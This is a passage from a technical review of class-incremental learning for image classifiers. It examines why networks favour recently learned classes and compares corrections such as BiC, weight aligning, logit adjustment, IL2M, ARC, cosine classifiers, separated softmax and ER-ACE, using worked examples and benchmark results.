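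They also connect the choice of task to out-of-distribution detection, which means recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a model knows. If every task has a detector that recognises its own images and rejects all others, the learner can choose the task by comparing the detectors' outputs. The detectors have to be very accurate. If each of ten detectors gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, the correct task receives 0.9 and the nine others receive 0.1 each. These scores sum to 1.8, so after normalisation the correct task has a probability of only 0.5.

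Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* that ordinary detectors fail to use available information. Detectors normally have no information about the inputs they must reject, but a class-incremental learner has exemplars from the other tasks and can use them to estimate how much more probable an image is under one task than under the rest.

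As Kim and colleagues stress, the theorems describe a trained network, not how training produced it. They therefore don't explain why the network picks the wrong task. Both an offset in favour of the newest task and inter-task confusion increase the loss on task prediction.

### A claim that the problem is insoluble

In *Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning*, Khademi Nori and Kim (2024) present a theorem about inter-task confusion. They argue that a discriminative classifier, which learns only the probability of each class given an image, can't in general reach the lowest possible loss over all classes, even if it forgets nothing.

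One analysis treats a classifier for $N$ classes as a collection of two-class problems, one for each pair, and arranges their losses in a table. The diagonal blocks hold pairs from the same task, such as cat and dog, and the other blocks hold pairs from different tasks, such as cat and cow. The analysis assumes that training minimises only the diagonal blocks, one after another. Its theorem states that a network with the lowest total loss on the diagonal is not optimal for the whole table if the two are "incompatible", meaning that different weights minimise them.

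Put this way, the conclusion is almost the same as the premise. If different weights minimise the two sums, a network that minimises one doesn't minimise the other. Khademi Nori and Kim assume that tasks are incompatible in this sense, and support the assumption by observing that networks in practice always forget. But forgetting shows only that training on new data moves the weights away from the old solution. It doesn't rule out a single set of weights that would suit both.

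The definition of the pair losses causes a more serious problem. The loss for cat and dog is the full classifier's loss on all cat and dog images, divided by $N-1$, so it includes cats that the network mistakes for cows. With two tasks of two classes each, the diagonal blocks contain the loss on every class, and their sum is always exactly one third of the sum over the whole table. The same weights therefore minimise both sums, so the theorem's premise can't hold. The idea of inter-task confusion is sound, but to express it, each pair loss would have to measure only the confusion between its two classes.

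The theorem's model of training is also narrower than common practice. A network that trains on cows with a softmax over all classes does compare cows with cats, but only on images of cows. This pushes the cat logit down, so the theorem leaves out the mechanism behind recency bias. Replay adds the same comparison on images of cats. Khademi Nori and Kim accept that a discriminative classifier trained with generated images of old classes can be optimal if those images follow the true distribution exactly. The obstacle is therefore missing data from earlier tasks rather than discriminative learning itself.

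They also hypothesize that methods which only prevent forgetting can't exceed an accuracy of $100/T$ per cent after $T$ tasks. A network reaches this figure if it classifies perfectly within tasks but always chooses the latest task, or chooses tasks at random. Their own results stay below the limit, and they call the discrepancy with some higher results in the survey by Masana and colleagues slight. But in that survey, Learning without Forgetting reached 30.2% after ten tasks without exemplars, about three times the proposed limit.

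As an alternative, Khademi Nori and Kim recommend generative classifiers, which model the images of each class separately and choose the class whose model fits best. Training them doesn't require images of different classes together. On CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, one reached 49.5% accuracy, compared with 54.1% for joint training and less than 10% for the methods that only restrain change. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of generative modelling, because these classifiers also add new parts for every class, which avoids overwriting what they learned before.

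## Corrections applied after training

If recency bias arises mainly because new classes score too high, lowering their scores after training should fix many errors, even though the network learns nothing more about the images. Applying such a correction therefore also tests this explanation. If a very simple correction improves accuracy a lot, that is good evidence that the bias is a simple distortion of the outputs.

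To compare the corrections, suppose a network learned cats and dogs in its first task and cows and horses in its second. For a photograph of a cat, its logits are 4.0 for cat, 2.0 for dog, 5.0 for cow and 3.0 for horse, so it predicts cow. A useful correction has to bring the cow logit below the cat logit for this photograph without mislabelling many photographs of cows.

### Balanced fine-tuning

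Castro, Marín-Jiménez and colleagues (2018), in *End-to-End Incremental Learning*, proposed a method known as EEIL, which adds a second round of training to each session:

1. The network trains for 40 passes on all the new images and the exemplars, with cross-entropy and distillation.
2. The method reduces the new images until every new class has as many as each old class, using herding to choose which ones to keep.
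3. The network trains for another 30 passes on this balanced set. The learning rate starts at 0.01, a tenth of its starting value in the first round.
4. The method stores exemplars of the new classes and deletes some old ones to make room.

In the last of ten CIFAR-100 tasks with 2,000 exemplars, the second step keeps about 22 of the 500 images in each new class. The network could forget part of what it just learned from the discarded images, so Castro and colleagues add a temporary distillation term for the new classes during the third step.

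With ten CIFAR-100 classes per task, EEIL had an average incremental accuracy of 63.6%, compared with 60.5% for iCaRL. iCaRL was better only with two tasks of 50 classes, where it led by one point. On 1,000 ImageNet classes in ten tasks, EEIL's average top-5 accuracy was 69.4% and iCaRL's was 62.5%. Top-5 accuracy counts a prediction as correct if the right class is among the five with the highest scores.

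Castro and colleagues measured the effect of the balanced round by training the same network with and without it, using the same extra variations of the training images. The round raised average accuracy from 59.2% to 63.8% with five classes per task, from 57.9% to 64.0% with ten, and from 57.2% to 63.2% with twenty.

The gain from the balanced round is only weak evidence that the outputs are the problem. *SS IL Separated Softmax* (2021), which includes EEIL in its comparisons, applies the balanced round to the feature layers as well as the last layer, so the gain could also come from better features or fewer errors among old classes, not only from a better balance between old and new classes.

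### BiC: two numbers fitted to held-out images

The method that Wu and colleagues proposed in 2019, BiC (short for bias correction), changes much less. Before training, it sets aside a tenth of the exemplars and an equal number of images per new class. The network trains on the rest with cross-entropy and distillation. BiC then freezes the whole network and adjusts only the logits:

$$\tilde z_k = \begin{cases} z_k & \text{for an old class,}\\ \alpha z_k + \beta & \text{for a new class.}\end{cases}$$

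All new classes share the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which BiC fits by minimising cross-entropy on the held-out images. If this gives $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\beta = -1.0$, the cow score for the cat photograph falls from 5.0 to 3.5, and the network predicts a cat.

A network that has memorised its exemplars shows little bias on those exemplars, so held-out images give a better idea of how it treats test images.

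BiC needs very little data to fit its two parameters. In the last of five CIFAR-100 tasks, the memory holds 25 exemplars for each of the 80 old classes, and BiC sets aside two or three of them per class, or about 250 images in total including those from new classes. Holding out more exemplars reduced final accuracy, from 56.7% with a tenth held out to 54.3% with a fifth and 51.2% with two fifths. Wu and colleagues attribute the decline to having fewer exemplars left for training the features.

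On 1,000 ImageNet classes learned in ten tasks, BiC's accuracy was on average 11.1 percentage points higher than EEIL's and 19.7 points higher than iCaRL's. EEIL was ahead after the second task, by 95.5% to 92.5%, but after the last task BiC had 73.2% and EEIL 52.0%. BiC's advantage grew as the number of exemplars per class fell, as we would expect from a correction for class imbalance. However, Wu and colleagues read EEIL's accuracies off a published graph, and the two methods differ in more than their corrections.

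On CIFAR-100, BiC was about as accurate as EEIL and iCaRL, though slightly less accurate than EEIL with tasks of five or ten classes. With five tasks, it was 16 points more accurate than the uncorrected network. This comparison is more informative because the gain came from adjusting the logits with only two free parameters.

### Weight aligning: a scale taken from the weights

Zhao and colleagues correct the logits without fitting anything to images. Their method, weight aligning, compares the average length of the last layer's weight vectors for old and new classes:

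$$\gamma = \frac{\text{mean length of the old classes' weight vectors}}{\text{mean length of the new classes' weight vectors}}.$$

It then multiplies every new weight vector by $\gamma$. The network has no bias terms, so this also multiplies every new logit by $\gamma$. If the average lengths are 1.4 and 2.0, then $\gamma = 0.7$. The cow score for the cat photograph falls from 5.0 to 3.5, below the cat score of 4.0. Any $\gamma$ below 0.8 would also have brought the cow score below the cat score.

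Unlike subtraction, scaling can increase the bias towards new classes when their logits are negative. Suppose all four logits were lower by 6, so that cat had −2.0 and cow had −1.0. The softmax probabilities would stay the same, because they depend only on the differences between logits. But multiplying the cow logit by 0.7 would raise it from −1.0 to −0.7, increasing its lead over cat from 1.0 to 1.3. Scaling can also make a correct prediction wrong. If an image of a cat gave logits of −0.8 for cat and −1.0 for cow, the network would predict cat before the correction and cow after it.

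To avoid this, Zhao and colleagues clip the last layer's weights after every training step so that none are negative. The features of most image networks are never negative either, so the logits can't be negative, and multiplying by a $\gamma$ below 1 can't raise a new class's score. Clipping also removes the negative weights that make a vector's length an unreliable measure of the size of its logits. Because the clipping happens during training, this version of weight aligning is not purely a correction applied after training.

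The effect of weight aligning depended strongly on how the network had been trained. The table shows final accuracy after five tasks on CIFAR-100.

| Training loss | Without weight aligning | With weight aligning |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 43.3% | 50.8% |
| Cross-entropy and distillation | 42.9% | 59.2% |

Distillation more than doubled the gain from the correction, from 7.5 to 16.3 points. Zhao and colleagues explain that distillation improves how the model ranks the old classes against each other, which helps little while a new class scores higher than all of them, but helps more once the correction lowers the new classes' scores.

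On 1,000 ImageNet classes, weight aligning reached a final top-5 accuracy of 81.1%, compared with 73.2% for BiC. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to their method training on all the exemplars instead of holding some back. But they took BiC's result from its original paper, so differences in training may also have contributed. On 100 ImageNet classes, the results were almost equal, with 84.1% for weight aligning and 84.4% for BiC.

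Zhao and colleagues also tried giving every weight vector the same length after training, but this was less accurate than weight aligning. This suggests that some of the variation in length within the old classes and within the new classes is useful, and that the harm comes mostly from the difference between the two groups.

### Subtracting the logarithm of class frequency

A third way to choose the correction is to calculate it from the number of training images. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-tail learning via logit adjustment*, developed this approach for long-tailed data, in which a few classes have many images and most have few. The version applied after training is

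$$\tilde z_c = z_c - \tau \log \pi_c ,$$

where $\pi_c$ is the class's share of the training images and $\tau$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\tau = 1$, it removes exactly the shift that Bayes' theorem predicts for a test set with equal classes. *Solutions for Fine-grained and Long-tailed Snake Species Recognition in SnakeCLEF 2022* (2022) applied logit adjustment to photographs of snakes, in which the commonest species had 6,472 images and the rarest had 5. At $\tau = 1$, the correction favours the rarest species over the commonest by 7.2.

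*D3Former* (2022) points out that in class-incremental learning, all old classes have the same number of exemplars and all new classes have the same number of images. The correction therefore usually needs only two class sizes, and it subtracts $\tau\log(n_{\text{new}}/n_{\text{old}})$ from every new logit, where $n_{\text{new}}$ and $n_{\text{old}}$ are the numbers of images per new class and per old class.

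This corrects the prediction for the cat photograph only if the imbalance is large enough. With 500 images per new class and 200 exemplars per old class, the cow score falls from 5.0 to 4.1, which is still above the cat score of 4.0. With 22 exemplars per old class, it falls to 1.9, well below the cat score. The correction is the same for every network trained on the same numbers of images, even if some are more biased than others.

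*Prior2Posterior* (2024), a study of long-tailed data, argues that class frequencies give the right correction only if the network has accurately learned the class probabilities of its training data, which a network of limited capacity may not do. It proposes estimating the correction from the network's own predictions instead.

The same adjustment can be made in the training loss. *Online Continual Learning via Logit Adjusted Softmax* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds $\tau\log\pi_c$ to each logit during training and leaves it out at test time. The added term accounts for the class frequencies, so the logits the network learns depend less on them. The network trains on each new image only once, with no signal marking the end of a task, so the method estimates the frequencies from the most recent batches.

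When CIFAR-100 was split into ten tasks, ordinary experience replay assigned about 38% of test images to the last task, although only 10% belonged there. With the adjustment, predictions were spread almost evenly across the tasks. Huang and colleagues also report a gain of 4.6 points over the best earlier method on CIFAR-10. These results support the view that class frequency is a major cause of over-predicting the last task, but the adjustment also affects the features, so the gain doesn't come from the last layer alone.

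### Which errors these corrections can repair

BiC, weight aligning and a frequency offset can all be written as $\alpha z_k + \beta$ for the new classes. Weight aligning sets $\alpha = \gamma$ and $\beta = 0$, and a frequency offset sets $\alpha = 1$. If $\alpha$ is positive and $z_a > z_b$ for two new classes, then

$$\alpha z_a + \beta > \alpha z_b + \beta ,$$

so the two classes stay in the same order. The old logits don't change relative to one another, so the old classes keep their order as well. BiC's formula would also permit a negative $\alpha$, which would reverse the order of the new classes, but such a value would make sense only if the network ranked them backwards.

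Every image therefore has just two possible answers after such a correction: the old class with the highest logit, $M_{\text{old}}$, and the new class with the highest logit, $M_{\text{new}}$. The network predicts the old one when

$$M_{\text{old}} > \alpha M_{\text{new}} + \beta .$$

If we plot each image with $M_{\text{new}}$ on the horizontal axis and $M_{\text{old}}$ on the vertical axis, the condition is a straight line. An offset moves the line up or down, weight aligning rotates it around the origin, and BiC can do both. Calling recency bias a simple distortion therefore means that one straight line should separate most images of old classes from most images of new ones.

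A linear correction can't fix errors in how classes rank within a group. If the photograph in the example showed a dog, lowering the cow score would only change the prediction from cow to cat. Accuracy after the correction therefore can't exceed the share of images for which the correct class already has the highest score in its group.

Belouadah and Popescu (2019) report error counts in *IL2M* that show how much this limit can vary. They trained two networks on 1,000 ImageNet classes in ten tasks, with 10,000 exemplars. One used cross-entropy alone, and the other was the network from iCaRL, which adds distillation. The table shows how each network classified the 45,000 test images of old classes after the last task.

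| Images of old classes | Cross-entropy alone | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to a new class | 30,740 | 29,253 |
| Assigned to the wrong old class | 5,514 | 14,156 |
| Classified correctly | 8,746 | 1,591 |

Both networks had a strong bias towards new classes. But of the images each network assigned to an old class, the first classified 61% correctly and the second only 10%. If the old-class images misclassified as new follow a similar pattern, lowering the new classes' scores would help the first network far more.

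This contradicts the result from Zhao and colleagues, who found that distillation helped the model tell old classes apart. Belouadah and Popescu suggest that distillation does harm when the teacher, which is the old network, was itself trained on unbalanced data. Zhao and colleagues' teacher was also trained on unbalanced data, so that can't be the whole explanation. The two groups also used different implementations and numbers of classes. Distillation can therefore raise or lower the limit on what a correction can achieve.

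### IL2M: a separate factor for each old class

Belouadah and Popescu's own correction, IL2M, raises the old scores instead of lowering the new ones. It relies on the observation that a network scores a class most reliably when the class is new and all its images are available. The method records the average score of each class at that point and uses it in later sessions. If the network predicts a new class, IL2M changes the score of every old class $i$ to

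$$\tilde z_i = z_i \times \frac{\mu_{\text{first}}(i)}{\mu_{\text{now}}(i)} \times \frac{m_{\text{now}}}{m_{\text{first}}}.$$

Here $\mu_{\text{first}}(i)$ is the class's average score when it was new, and $\mu_{\text{now}}(i)$ is its current average on the exemplars. The terms $m_{\text{first}}$ and $m_{\text{now}}$ are the average scores for all the classes that were new in that first session and in the current one, and they compensate for differences in scale between the networks. IL2M leaves the scores unchanged if the network already predicts an old class.

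For the cat photograph, suppose the average score for cats has fallen from 12 to 8, while $m$ has fallen from 10 to 9. The cat score becomes 4.0 × 1.5 × 0.9 = 5.4, which is higher than the cow score of 5.0. As in weight aligning, negative scores are a problem, because the same factor of 1.35 would lower a score of −2.0 to −2.7.

Unlike a shared factor, these separate factors can change how the old classes rank against each other. If the combined factor for dog were 3, the dog score would rise from 2.0 to 6.0 and the network would predict a dog, which would be right for a photograph of a dog but is wrong for this photograph of a cat. A later survey, *A Comprehensive Study of Class Incremental Learning Algorithms for Visual Tasks* (Belouadah, Popescu and Kanellos, 2020), groups IL2M with BiC and weight aligning under the form $\alpha z + \beta$. This form does not show that IL2M has no single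 $\alpha$ for all old classes.

Belouadah and Popescu measured the imbalance in scores by averaging the logit of the correct class over training images. The average was higher for new classes than for old ones by 2.4 with 20,000 exemplars, 4.0 with 10,000 and 6.5 with 5,000. If class frequency alone caused the imbalance, the offset between new and old classes on the same image would grow by only $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$ each time the memory halved. The comparison is rough because the measured gap is between different images, but it suggests that a small memory lowers old-class scores for reasons besides class frequency.

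The next table gives average top-1 accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet classes split into ten tasks. It includes versions of IL2M with some parts removed. Training on all classes at once reached 73.0%.

| Correction | 20,000 exemplars | 10,000 exemplars | 5,000 exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 42.3% | 32.2% |
| Balanced fine-tuning | 52.1% | 47.0% | 37.2% |
| Class averages only | 53.5% | 47.6% | 42.2% |
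| Network averages only | 51.9% | 43.6% | 31.7% |
| Both, for every image | 55.2% | 49.6% | 42.5% |
| Full IL2M | 56.4% | 50.8% | 44.1% |

IL2M helped most when the memory was small. Most of that gain came from the class averages, and the network averages had little effect on their own. On faces, where the uncorrected network already reached 91.1% with 20,000 exemplars, IL2M added only 0.9 points. Without exemplars, IL2M can't calculate the current class averages, so it brings no improvement.

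### Adaptive Retention and Correction: using the test images

A model that stores no exemplars still sees its old classes at test time. *Adaptive Retention & Correction* (ARC), by Chen, Goldblum and colleagues (2024; presented at ICLR 2025), uses those unlabelled test images to reduce recency bias. It handles each image according to the network's first prediction.

If the network confidently predicts an old class for an image, ARC treats that prediction as the correct label. It uses the label to take one training step on the last layer, keeping the features frozen, and then classifies the image again. The loss for this step includes an extra term that favours confident predictions. Over many images, these steps strengthen the old classes in the last layer.

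If the network predicts a class from the latest task, ARC checks whether the image might belong to an old one. It calculates

$$w = \frac{c}{\hat c},$$

where $c$ is the highest probability over all classes and $\hat c$ is the highest probability when softmax includes only the old classes. For the cat photograph, cow has a probability of 0.64 among all four classes. Among cats and dogs alone, cat has a probability of 0.88. This gives $w = 0.73$. A clear photograph of a cow, with logits of 0 for both cat and dog, would have a $w$ of about 1.7, because the network would have no preference between the two old classes. A low $w$ therefore suggests an old image that the network has mislabelled, and ARC corrects images for which $w$ falls below a fixed threshold.

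For such an image, ARC gives each task $i$ a score:

$$S_i = \max_{k\in C^i}\;\frac{e^{z_k/T^{\,t-i}}}{\sum_{j\in C^1\cup\dots\cup C^i} e^{z_j/T^{\,t-i}}}.$$

Each task's score is thus calculated using only its own classes and those of earlier tasks, so later classes can't lower it. The first tasks are compared with fewer classes, which would give them an advantage, so a temperature $T$ above 1 compensates by flattening their probabilities. With $T = 1.1$, the cat photograph scores 0.86 for the first task and 0.64 for the second, so ARC chooses the first task and predicts a cat.

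This step can also move an image past several recent tasks to a much older one, which BiC and weight aligning can't do. Chen and colleagues designed it to do this because they also saw a bias among old tasks. After the last of ten tasks, their network assigned many images from the first task to the latest one, but it also favoured the sixth, eighth and ninth tasks over earlier ones. Ma and Zhu found that recall falls with the age of a class, which also suggests such a bias. A correction that only divides classes into old and new doesn't remove the bias among old tasks.

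Chen and colleagues added ARC to eight methods, four of which stored no exemplars. All eight used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. In ten-task sequences, ARC raised final accuracy by an average of 2.7 points on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-R, a collection of cartoons, graffiti and other renderings of 200 classes. Training on confident predictions added 1.8 points on average when used alone, and reassigning suspect images by itself added 1.1 to 1.2.

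On ImageNet-R, 88.4% of the confident predictions that ARC used as labels were correct. Of the images it flagged as mislabelled, 71.9% came from old tasks. The other 28% came from the latest task, so reassigning them to an old task is always wrong. Only 1.9% of images qualified for reassignment with L2P, which keeps no exemplars, compared with 7.4% with iCaRL. The network's confidence therefore helps to identify recency bias, but it doesn't cleanly separate images from old tasks from those in the latest one.

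### What the corrections need

The corrections differ in the information they require, and this often decides which of them a learner can use.

| Correction | Information required | Can change the order within the old or new group |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced fine-tuning | Exemplars | Yes |
| BiC | Exemplars, some of them held out from training | No, if $\alpha$ is positive |
| Weight aligning | Weights of the last layer | No |
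| Frequency offset | Number of training images per class | Only if class sizes differ within a group |
| IL2M | Exemplars and stored average scores | Yes, among old classes |
| ARC | A stream of test images that includes old classes | Yes |

A frequency offset also needs exemplars in practice, because without them the offset becomes infinite and the network never predicts a new class. The formula for weight aligning doesn't require exemplars, although Zhao and colleagues tested it with them. ARC needs neither exemplars nor class counts, but it keeps updating the network's last layer during testing, so the prediction for one image can depend on earlier images.

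Belouadah and colleagues compared four of these corrections under the same conditions, across 20 combinations of image set, memory size and number of tasks. They scored each method by dividing the gap between its accuracy and that of joint training by the gap between joint training and 100%, so lower scores are better. They ran every experiment with exemplars chosen by herding, and repeated the experiments for most of the main methods with random exemplars.

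| Correction | Herding | Random exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.19 | 6.40 |
| IL2M | 4.95 | 6.22 |
| Balanced fine-tuning | 4.70 | not reported |
| BiC | 4.03 | 4.42 |
| Frequency offset | 3.62 | 4.85 |

When exemplars were chosen by herding, the frequency offset performed best of the methods in the study, although it has no parameters to fit. BiC did better than the offset with random exemplars. BiC also trains with distillation, unlike the other methods in this table, so the comparison reflects that difference as well as the corrections.

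With the smallest memory, BiC lost more accuracy than the other corrections when the number of tasks rose from 10 to 50. On CIFAR-100, where that memory held 250 exemplars, its average top-5 accuracy with ten tasks was 83.5%, compared with 79.1% for the frequency offset. With 50 tasks it fell to 19.6%, below the 54.8% of a network with no correction. Belouadah and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage of held-out images. By the last of the 50 tasks, the memory held only two or three exemplars for each old class, so the tenth that BiC held out was less than one image per class. The frequency offset reached 57.9% in the same setting, so a correction of the same form still helped when it didn't need held-out data.

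## Corrections built into training or into the classifier

BiC and weight aligning adjust a network's scores after training on mostly new images has already changed its features and the weight vectors of its old classes. Other methods act earlier. Some use a classification rule that makes it harder for new classes to gain an advantage, and others change the training loss so that new images lower the scores of old classes less.

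### Classifying by class means

iCaRL trains a last layer but doesn't classify with it. After each session, it passes the exemplars $P_y$ of every class $y$ through the current network and averages their features:

$$\mu_y = \frac{1}{|P_y|}\sum_{p\in P_y}\phi(p).$$

It then assigns a test image to the class with the closest mean:

$$y^* = \arg\min_y \|\phi(x)-\mu_y\|.$$

Rebuffi and colleagues scale all feature vectors and class means to length one. The squared distance between a mean and a feature vector is then $2 - 2\mu_y^\top\phi(x)$, so the closest mean is also the one with the largest product $\mu_y^\top\phi(x)$. Choosing the closest mean therefore works like a last layer without bias terms in which every weight vector has length one, except that the weight vectors are computed directly from the current features instead of being learned.

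This matters when the features move. In the earlier example, the weight vectors were (1, 0) for cats and (0, 1) for cows. Training on cows moved the features of cat photographs to (1, 2), so the network labelled them cows. The class means move with the features. Scaled to length one, the cat mean is now (0.45, 0.89) and the cow mean is (0, 1). A cat photograph at (1, 2), scaled the same way, has a dot product of 1.00 with the cat mean and 0.89 with the cow mean, so the rule labels it a cat. Rebuffi and colleagues store exemplars as images because stored features would go out of date as the network changes.

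Hou and colleagues compared the two rules on CIFAR-100, split into two halves of 50 classes. An iCaRL network that classified with its last layer tended to label images as new classes and reached 51.8% accuracy. When it used class means instead, its predictions were much more balanced and accuracy was 59.1%. Łapacz and colleagues made the same change over longer sequences and found gains of about 10 to 13 points.

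Assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean can't restore a distinction that the features have lost. It also doesn't account for how widely the images of a class are spread. Suppose each image has a single feature, which ranges from −4 to 4 with a mean of 0 for the old class, and from 5 to 7 with a mean of 6 for the new one. The boundary is then at 3, so the rule assigns old images between 3 and 4 to the new class. If old classes become more scattered as the network changes, this rule can favour new classes too.

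### Cosine classifiers

Hou and colleagues' method, LUCIR, keeps a trained last layer but removes all lengths from its scores. The logit depends only on the angle $\theta_c$ between the features and the weight vector:

$$z_c = \eta\,\frac{w_c^\top\phi(x)}{\|w_c\|\,\|\phi(x)\|} = \eta\cos\theta_c .$$

The classifier has no bias terms, and all classes share the learned factor $\eta$. If the weight vectors of an old and a new class both have a cosine of 0.3 with an image's feature vector, the two classes get the same score, regardless of the weight vectors' lengths.

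The factor $\eta$ is necessary because cosines lie between −1 and 1. Without it, the correct class among 100 would get a probability of only 7%, even with a cosine of 1 for that class and −1 for all the others. With $\eta = 10$, the probability is almost 100%.

A weight vector can also favour new classes by its direction, so LUCIR has two further losses. One holds the old weight vectors fixed and penalises any change in the direction of an image's features between the old network and the new one. The other applies to exemplars. It finds the two new classes with the highest scores for the exemplar and adds

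$$\sum_{k=1}^{2}\max\big(0.5-\cos\theta_y+\cos\theta_k,\;0\big),$$

where $y$ is the correct old class. If a cat exemplar has a cosine of 0.6 with cat and 0.5 with cow, the cow term is 0.4, although the network already classifies the exemplar correctly.

In the same two-task test, LUCIR reached 62.3% with its last layer and 60.2% with class means, so a trained last layer can classify better than class means when training distorts it less. That test had only one step from old classes to new ones. In Kim and Han's longer sequence on ImageNet, retraining LUCIR's last layer still added 21.8 points.

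### Leaving old classes out of the loss

The simplest change to the loss is to compute the softmax over only the current task's classes, so that new images no longer change the old classes' weight vectors. Masana and colleagues tested this without exemplars on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. Fine-tuning reached a final accuracy of 7.9% with the usual loss over all classes and 10.1% with the loss over only the current classes.

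Both results are close to the 10% that a network can reach by predicting only the last ten classes, so the change removed little of the bias. The features still change to fit the new classes, and the new weight vectors are trained without any old images to keep their scores down.

Masana and colleagues also froze the features after the first task and trained only the last layer. Final accuracy was 5.3% with the loss over all classes and 14.4% with the loss over current classes. The loss over current classes leaves the old classes' weight vectors unchanged, so with frozen features, the old logits for any image also stay the same. The 9.1-point difference therefore shows how much harm the downward push does within the last layer alone. Replaying 2,000 exemplars with the loss over all classes raised the frozen network's accuracy to only 11.3%.

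In *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes*, Zeno, Golan and colleagues (2018) proposed a version called the labels trick. It limits softmax to the classes whose labels occur in the current batch. If a batch contains only the digits 3 and 4, only their two logits enter the loss. The method doesn't need a signal that a new task has begun, because it can read which classes are present from the labels. On Split-MNIST, the trick raised average accuracy from about 20% to about 50% for all the methods in their comparison.

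With the labels trick, the network learns nothing from a batch that contains a single class, since softmax over one class always gives a probability of one. Replay also changes the trick's effect, because exemplars bring old classes back into the batch and therefore into the loss.

### What one batch does to the logits

Two other losses, separated softmax and the asymmetric loss of ER-ACE, treat new images and exemplars differently. Separated softmax compares new images only with new classes and exemplars only with old ones. ER-ACE compares new images only with the new classes in the batch, but exemplars with all classes.

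Suppose the old classes are cat and dog, the new ones are cow and horse, and a batch contains photographs of a cow and a horse and an exemplar of a cat. Early in the session, the network mistakes the cow for a cat and gives it logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog, 1 for cow and 0 for horse. For each logit, the table shows the target minus the predicted probability, which is how strongly the cow photograph pushes that logit up or down. The last column lists the logits that the cat exemplar pushes down.

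| Loss | Cat | Dog | Cow | Horse | Cat exemplar pushes down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes | −0.53 | −0.20 | +0.80 | −0.07 | Dog, cow, horse |
| Labels trick | −0.67 | 0 | +0.76 | −0.09 | Cow, horse |
| Separated softmax | 0 | 0 | +0.27 | −0.27 | Dog |
| ER-ACE | 0 | 0 | +0.27 | −0.27 | Dog, cow, horse |

With the ordinary loss, most of the downward push is on the logit for cat, the class the network confuses with the new one. The labels trick protects only dog, which is absent from the batch, and pushes cat's logit down harder than the ordinary loss does. Separated softmax and ER-ACE don't push on either old logit when the image is from the new class, but only ER-ACE uses the exemplar to train the network to distinguish cats from cows.

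### Separated softmax

Ahn, Kwak and colleagues (2020), in *SS-IL*, introduced separated softmax. For an image of class $y$, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{j\in G} e^{z_j}},$$

where $G$ contains all old classes if $y$ is old, and all new classes if $y$ is new. Their method, SS-IL, also guarantees a fixed number of exemplars in every batch and applies distillation separately within each old task.

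They chose this form of distillation because the old network is itself biased. When they gave it images from a new task, it assigned most of them to classes from the most recent old task. Distillation over all old classes together would train the new network to reproduce this bias. Using a separate softmax for each task transfers only the old network's relative scores for classes within that task.

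Adding 5 to the logits of all new classes changes neither the separated softmax loss nor the distillation loss, so these losses don't set the level of the new-class logits relative to the old ones. That level depends only indirectly on the starting weights, weight decay and changes in the shared features. The loss therefore doesn't guarantee the balance that SS-IL achieves in experiments.

Ahn and colleagues found that separated softmax made predictions much more balanced on 1,000 ImageNet classes learned in ten tasks. With 10,000 exemplars, a network without it strongly favoured new classes, even when every batch contained a guaranteed number of exemplars. Separated softmax alone reduced this bias, and combining it with the guaranteed exemplars reduced it most.

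The guaranteed exemplars on their own made the network less accurate than ordinary batches did. This is surprising if class frequency causes the bias, because guaranteeing exemplars makes the classes less unbalanced. In the tenth task, a new class appears about 117 times as often as an old one in ordinary batches, but only 36 times as often in batches of 128 new images and 32 exemplars. The network may have been less accurate because it sees each exemplar about 300 times in 100 passes and memorises it, after which the exemplar hardly affects training.

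The next table shows how much of SS-IL's advantage comes from separated softmax. Ahn and colleagues trained all four networks with 20,000 exemplars and distillation within each task, and measured average top-1 accuracy over the sequence.

| Correction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.8% |
| BiC's adjustment of the logits | 63.8% |
| Balanced fine-tuning | 64.8% |
| Separated softmax and guaranteed exemplars | 65.3% |

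Separated softmax, which keeps new images from affecting old logits, added 8.5 points, only slightly more than the 8.0 added by balanced fine-tuning, which corrects the result afterwards. In the main comparison with the same memory, SS-IL led the full BiC method by 4.7 points, so much of that lead must come from other parts of SS-IL, such as the distillation.

SS-IL had a clear advantage with small memories. When the memory shrank from 20,000 exemplars to 5,000, its average accuracy fell from 65.2% to 63.5%, while that of plain fine-tuning with exemplars fell from 53.5% to 38.1%. This fits the design of SS-IL's loss, in which a shortage of exemplars no longer makes training push old-class scores down harder.

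### ER-ACE: old and new classes compete only in replay

In *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (2022), Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues studied online learning, in which the network sees each new image only once, in small batches. They found that experience replay disrupts the features of old classes within a few training steps of starting a new task. The network hasn't yet learned to recognise the new images, so their features lie close to those of old classes or between them. The ordinary loss immediately pushes the new and old features apart, which produces large gradients on the old classes.

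Their remedy lets the network first learn the new classes among themselves. In the 2021 version of the paper, the loss for one step is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACE}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}\big(X^{\text{bf}},\,C_{\text{old}}\cup C_{\text{curr}}\big)+\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}}\big(X^{\text{in}},\,C_{\text{curr}}\big).$$

The first term is cross-entropy on the replayed images $X^{\text{bf}}$ over all classes. The second is cross-entropy on the incoming images $X^{\text{in}}$ over $C_{\text{curr}}$, the classes in the incoming batch. Cats and cows compete only on images drawn from memory, so the loss can't lower cat scores in favor of cows until some cow images are in memory. This competition therefore depends on the class frequencies in memory, where the new classes have no large majority.

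Caccia and colleagues confirmed the effect on the features with a related loss based on distances between images. When the loss pushed new images away from old ones, the features of stored images changed sharply at the start of each task. They changed less when the loss pushed new images away only from other classes in the incoming batch. With ER-ACE, accuracy on old classes hardly fell when a new task began, and overall accuracy was on average 36% higher, in relative terms, than with experience replay.

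They also report that the network still learns the new classes when old classes are shielded from new images, but that it learns the current task poorly when the replayed images are separated too, as in SS-IL. Wen, Heinis and Choi (2025), in *Inclusive Training Separation and Implicit Knowledge Interaction for Balanced Online Class-Incremental Learning*, compared the methods in the same online setting. The table gives each method's final accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

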